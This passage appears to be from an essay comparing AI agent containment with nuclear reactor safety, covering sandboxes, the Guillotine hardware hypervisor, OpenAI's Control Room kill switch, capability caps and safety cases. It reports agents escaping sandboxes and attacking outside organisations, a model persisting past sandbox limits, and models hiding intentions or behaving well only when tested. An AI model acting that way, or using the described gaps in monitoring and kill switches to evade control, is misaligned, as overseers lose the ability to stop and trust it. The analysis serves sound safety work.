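Cutting the connection works a little like the sea around Plum Island. If the agent is completely cut off, it can't reach the systems it might harm. But it may still try to get out, and the isolation doesn't limit what it could do if it succeeded. A sealed test also shows less of what the agent would do outside.

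Attacks by friendly teams give some idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that team A also found. Team B found half of the flaws that team A found, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But if both teams run on the same model, they will probably find the same easy flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Even an accurate count doesn't limit the harm that a single remaining flaw could allow.

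In November OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training, but once people use a model for real work, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on other controls. A reactor stays inside its containment building for its whole working life, but developers eventually release a successful agent from its sandbox.

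### Hardware with physical fail-safes

Most sandboxes share a processor with the program they contain, and the program can study and attack that shared hardware. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the separation between them into the hardware. Its design is a *hypervisor*, a system that controls other software's access to the machine.

In an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the program it controls can run on the same processor core, and traces left in shared caches may reveal what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine gives the AI model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, and no wire runs from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or storage device, the model leaves a request in a shared area, and the hypervisor inspects it before carrying it out. The hypervisor can also pause the model, examine its memory, stop it from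 creating new program code, or turn off its power.

Mickens and colleagues add physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants, in case this isolation fails. A machine could disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre. Milder steps include removing all the model's connections but leaving it powered so that people can examine it. If the hypervisor detects certain internal errors, it restarts with the model offline.

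Important decisions require a vote among several administrators, which should make it harder for an AI to persuade people to release it. Suppose there are five administrators, a bad decision needs three votes, and the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If they decide independently, the AI wins the vote about 0.9% of the time. If any argument that persuades one would persuade them all, it wins 10% of the time, the same as with a single administrator.

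The physical fail-safes have a great advantage over software barriers, because disconnecting a cable stops a signal no matter how capable the system sending it is. Engineers can therefore test the mechanism thousands of times with no AI present, and the results will still apply to a superintelligence, provided it can't tamper with the mechanism beforehand.

But someone or something has to decide when to disconnect the cable. Mickens and colleagues leave that decision to a detector of bad behaviour, which they treat as a "black box". They suggest several ways to build one, but if it misses an attack, the fail-safe may never operate. Until the detector or the administrators intervene, the model can keep sending out anything the rules allow.

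Guillotine is also a proposal for models already in use, while the incidents at OpenAI happened during training and testing. Its designers would have to build the hardware, prove that the hypervisor's software is correct, and have skilled attackers try to defeat the whole system. They also want laws requiring developers of dangerous models to use such hardware, and regular inspections for tampering. The idea has some support in the industry. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, wants kill switches built into future hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

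### Stopping an agent quickly

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping AI models in its research computers. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The software refuses the request if someone has ordered the job to stop, and it refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down.

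OpenAI says the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay occurs because the software temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The company put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change their own jobs, and those changes might disable a safeguard placed there.

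In one respect, a computer is easier to stop than a reactor, because it does nothing once switched off, while fission products keep giving off heat after a shutdown, as they did at Fukushima. An agent also can't escape Control Room by breaking it, because a breakdown stops the agent too. The agent would have to obtain or fake permission to continue.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done outside the test. Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have returned the stolen data, and a copy running on somebody else's computer would not need permission from Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job itself may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent had already started might therefore continue unless something else stopped it.

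The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the order. The total time an agent has is

T = time to notice + time to decide + 35 seconds.

The testers took between three days and about seven months to discover the incidents of 2026. Three days is roughly 7,400 times as long as the last delay of 35 seconds, so faster monitoring would help far more than removing that delay. OpenAI now monitors all its internal uses of models with tools. This new monitoring has a 20% compute overhead, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

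Human supervisors may also stop paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of the actions the tool asked permission for, and looked less carefully as the requests accumulated. Anthropic has since built an automatic system that catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps.

Holding an agent's output in a queue would make a stop order more useful. If every message waited an hour before leaving, and monitors noticed trouble within that hour, people could delete the message. Unlike iodine in a slowly leaking reactor building, messages don't become safer while they wait. The delay helps only if the monitors can recognise a harmful message, and it would make many ordinary tasks impractical.

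According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has used the system. The best evidence would come from unannounced drills, in which OpenAI has agents attempt forbidden actions at random times and measures the whole delay, including the time people take to decide. Drills would also show whether staff now stop a run after an alarm, which they did not do in June.

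### Capping capability

A small reactor can be safe without much land around it because it contains little radioactive material. OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for AI. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote on 22 November that developers should agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they pass each threshold. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities.

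These limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. He and Brockman think this applies even to a system that shares human aims perfectly. They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor the model.

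Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model reads N pieces of text and gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next at step i, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely pieces of text. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

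Developers can measure a model's perplexity safely, without giving it any tools or connections. Perplexity is probably also harder to fake than good behaviour, since training directly rewards the model for predicting text well. In both respects, measuring perplexity is like measuring a reactor's fuel before a test.

Nobody has a rule for turning a measurement of perplexity into a limit on harm. In a reactor, by contrast, doubling the power doubles the iodine-131 in the core, regardless of who designed the reactor or what its operators intend.

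A cap does not need an exact prediction, only an upper limit. Let x be the perplexity of a model. The cap would work if people knew a function f such that

harm ≤ f(x)

for every agent that anyone could build from the model. For very weak models, there is some basis for such a limit: a program that can barely complete a sentence can't run a hacking campaign, whatever tools it has. For stronger ones, the harm depends on later training, on tools and passwords, and on how many copies work together. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did things that a single agent might not have managed.

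Perplexity does not capture some of these differences. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that it leaves out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to retrain its underlying model to make later versions. Agents built from the same underlying model can therefore behave quite differently.

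OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already sets capability thresholds. It calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. These classes track harm more closely than perplexity does, but testers must find out what a model can do before they can classify it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels for AI, based partly on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. It would test the levels against real incidents, which seems a sensible start. Researchers could also train and equip many models to be as dangerous as possible in isolated tests, then check whether the worst result at each level of perplexity predicts the worst result at the next. A long run of accurate predictions would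 make a cap more credible, though all the evidence would come from below the critical regime.

Enforcing a cap would also be a problem. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman expect the criteria to require some judgement, and their proposal leaves open who would enforce them. A low enough cap would limit the harm by keeping systems out of the critical regime. That would be closer to deciding not to build the large reactor than to testing it in an exclusion zone.

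Developers can also limit what an agent can access. An agent can't steal a password that never enters its sandbox, and one that can only read a database can't delete the records. Anthropic's desktop product confines the damage Claude can do to one folder, until the user connects it to other services. Within that folder, this comes close to a known inventory, but it excludes access that many useful tasks need.

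### Protecting what is outside

When the barriers failed at Fukushima, moving people away still reduced the harm. There is no area to evacuate around an agent on the Internet, but people can make computer systems and institutions harder to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do. Anthropic expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve.

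AI can help make widely used software more secure. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research environment found flaws in such software, and OpenAI reported the flaws to suppliers and contributed repairs to open-source projects. Each repair protects systems well beyond OpenAI from both human attackers and AI agents.

But defenders have to install repairs faster than attackers find flaws. If people discover λ flaws a week and each remains open for an average of t weeks, the average number of known flaws that are still open is

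L = λ × t.

If ten flaws are found each week and each takes eight weeks to repair, 80 are unrepaired at any time. If AI finds flaws five times as fast and repairs still take eight weeks, that number rises to 400. Companies would have to cut repair time to 1.6 weeks to get back to 80. This calculation leaves out flaws that only an attacker knows about.

Institutions can add delays and independent checks. Banks could hold unusual payments until a second person approves them, and companies that make DNA to order could verify their customers and screen the sequences. A software registry could inspect new packages before anyone installs them. These checks target the ways an agent gets money, materials and help, and they may work even if nobody detects its escape.

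Hardening also works against every agent, including a stolen model or one that a careless developer has released, whereas a sandbox at OpenAI gives no protection against agents running elsewhere.

Its weakness is that a laboratory controls very little of what it would need to protect. A reactor's operator controls the exclusion area, and a government can order a town to evacuate. For AI, millions of organisations would have to repair their own computers, and an agent needs only a few that haven't. Before a test, a laboratory could warn the companies it considers likely targets and give them a contact, much as the BORAX team arranged evacuation buses. But in 2026 agents attacked organisations that the testers hadn't expected to be targets.

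Mock attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, like those the NRC runs at nuclear plants, would show whether the defences were improving. They would bound the harm from a test only if the defenders could show that every important system would survive an attack by the strongest agent, which is a harder version of the problem of securing one sandbox.

The table compares the measures with the four conditions.

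| Measure | Known inventory | Weakening with distance and time | Indifference to barriers | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training | No | A gap instead of distance, if complete | No | Some, if monitors notice attempts |
| Guillotine | No | A gap once someone cuts the connection | No, but the cable cutter doesn't depend on it | Yes, if the detector works |
| Control Room | No | No | No | Yes, after someone notices |
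| Capability caps | Partly, with no conversion to harm | No | Only for weak agents | Perhaps, if the cap keeps models easy to monitor |
| Hardening | Reduces what an agent can use, by an unknown amount | Some, if systems are separate | No | More, through delays and checks |

### The case for a partial equivalent

Developers could combine these measures and make models more capable in small steps. Argonne's engineers gradually increased the severity of their tests before they destroyed BORAX-I. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly used smaller training runs to test its safeguards while keeping its largest planned run on hold. If each model is only slightly more capable than one already studied thoroughly, testers have a reasonable basis for estimating what it can do. Specialists or earlier models may also still be capable enough to check the sandbox.

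The limits are also more likely to fail separately if they work in different ways. Three sandboxes may all run the same faulty software, but a mistake in a sandbox is less likely to coincide with a fault in the model's training, a missed alarm and a jammed cable cutter. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has also rearranged its network so that an agent that takes over one job does not automatically gain access to the Internet or internal networks.

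Developers could then set out the whole argument in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Control Room now requires every research job that runs agents to have an approved safety case.

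A safety case for a new agent might include these claims: the previous model could not escape with the same tools, the new one is only a little more capable, stronger attackers have failed to get out, staff have stopped every simulated escape within a minute, and no password in the sandbox opens anything important. Critics could challenge each claim separately. With a similar document before Castle Bravo, a reviewer might have questioned the assumption that dangerous fallout would come only from a narrow column.

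Some evidence suggests that developers will act on bad results. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to exceed its authority. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that OpenAI's safety-case plan would be a vast improvement if the company fully carried it out, but did not know whether it would be enough.

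For agents clearly below the critical regime, this combination could provide most of the protection of an exclusion area. Their limited abilities would cap the harm, and the other measures would allow for moderate errors in estimating those abilities.

### The case against

Small increases in capability can produce large changes in behaviour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a new, more persistent model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. The SPERT engineers saw a similarly sudden change when two tests passed uneventfully and the next produced large pressures. Their test was bounded, but an AI agent's first step into the critical regime would not be.

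Several different limits on an agent may also fail for the same reason. Monitoring often depends on the model writing down what it intends to do. If training teaches it to hide its intentions, monitoring reveals less, the people who could stop it see no reason to, and the results of earlier tests become misleading. David Robinson, who formerly led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warned that the newest models may recognise a test and behave well only during it. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he also thinks that AI companies lack the redundancy and careful planning of nuclear plants, even though a major loss of control would do much more harm than a single meltdown.

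OpenAI treats safety cases for AI as something to work towards, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If every other argument in a reactor's safety case fails, the inventory of radioactive material still limits how much can be released. The safety case for an agent in the critical regime would ultimately depend on a judgement that it won't get out, or that it won't do much harm if it does.
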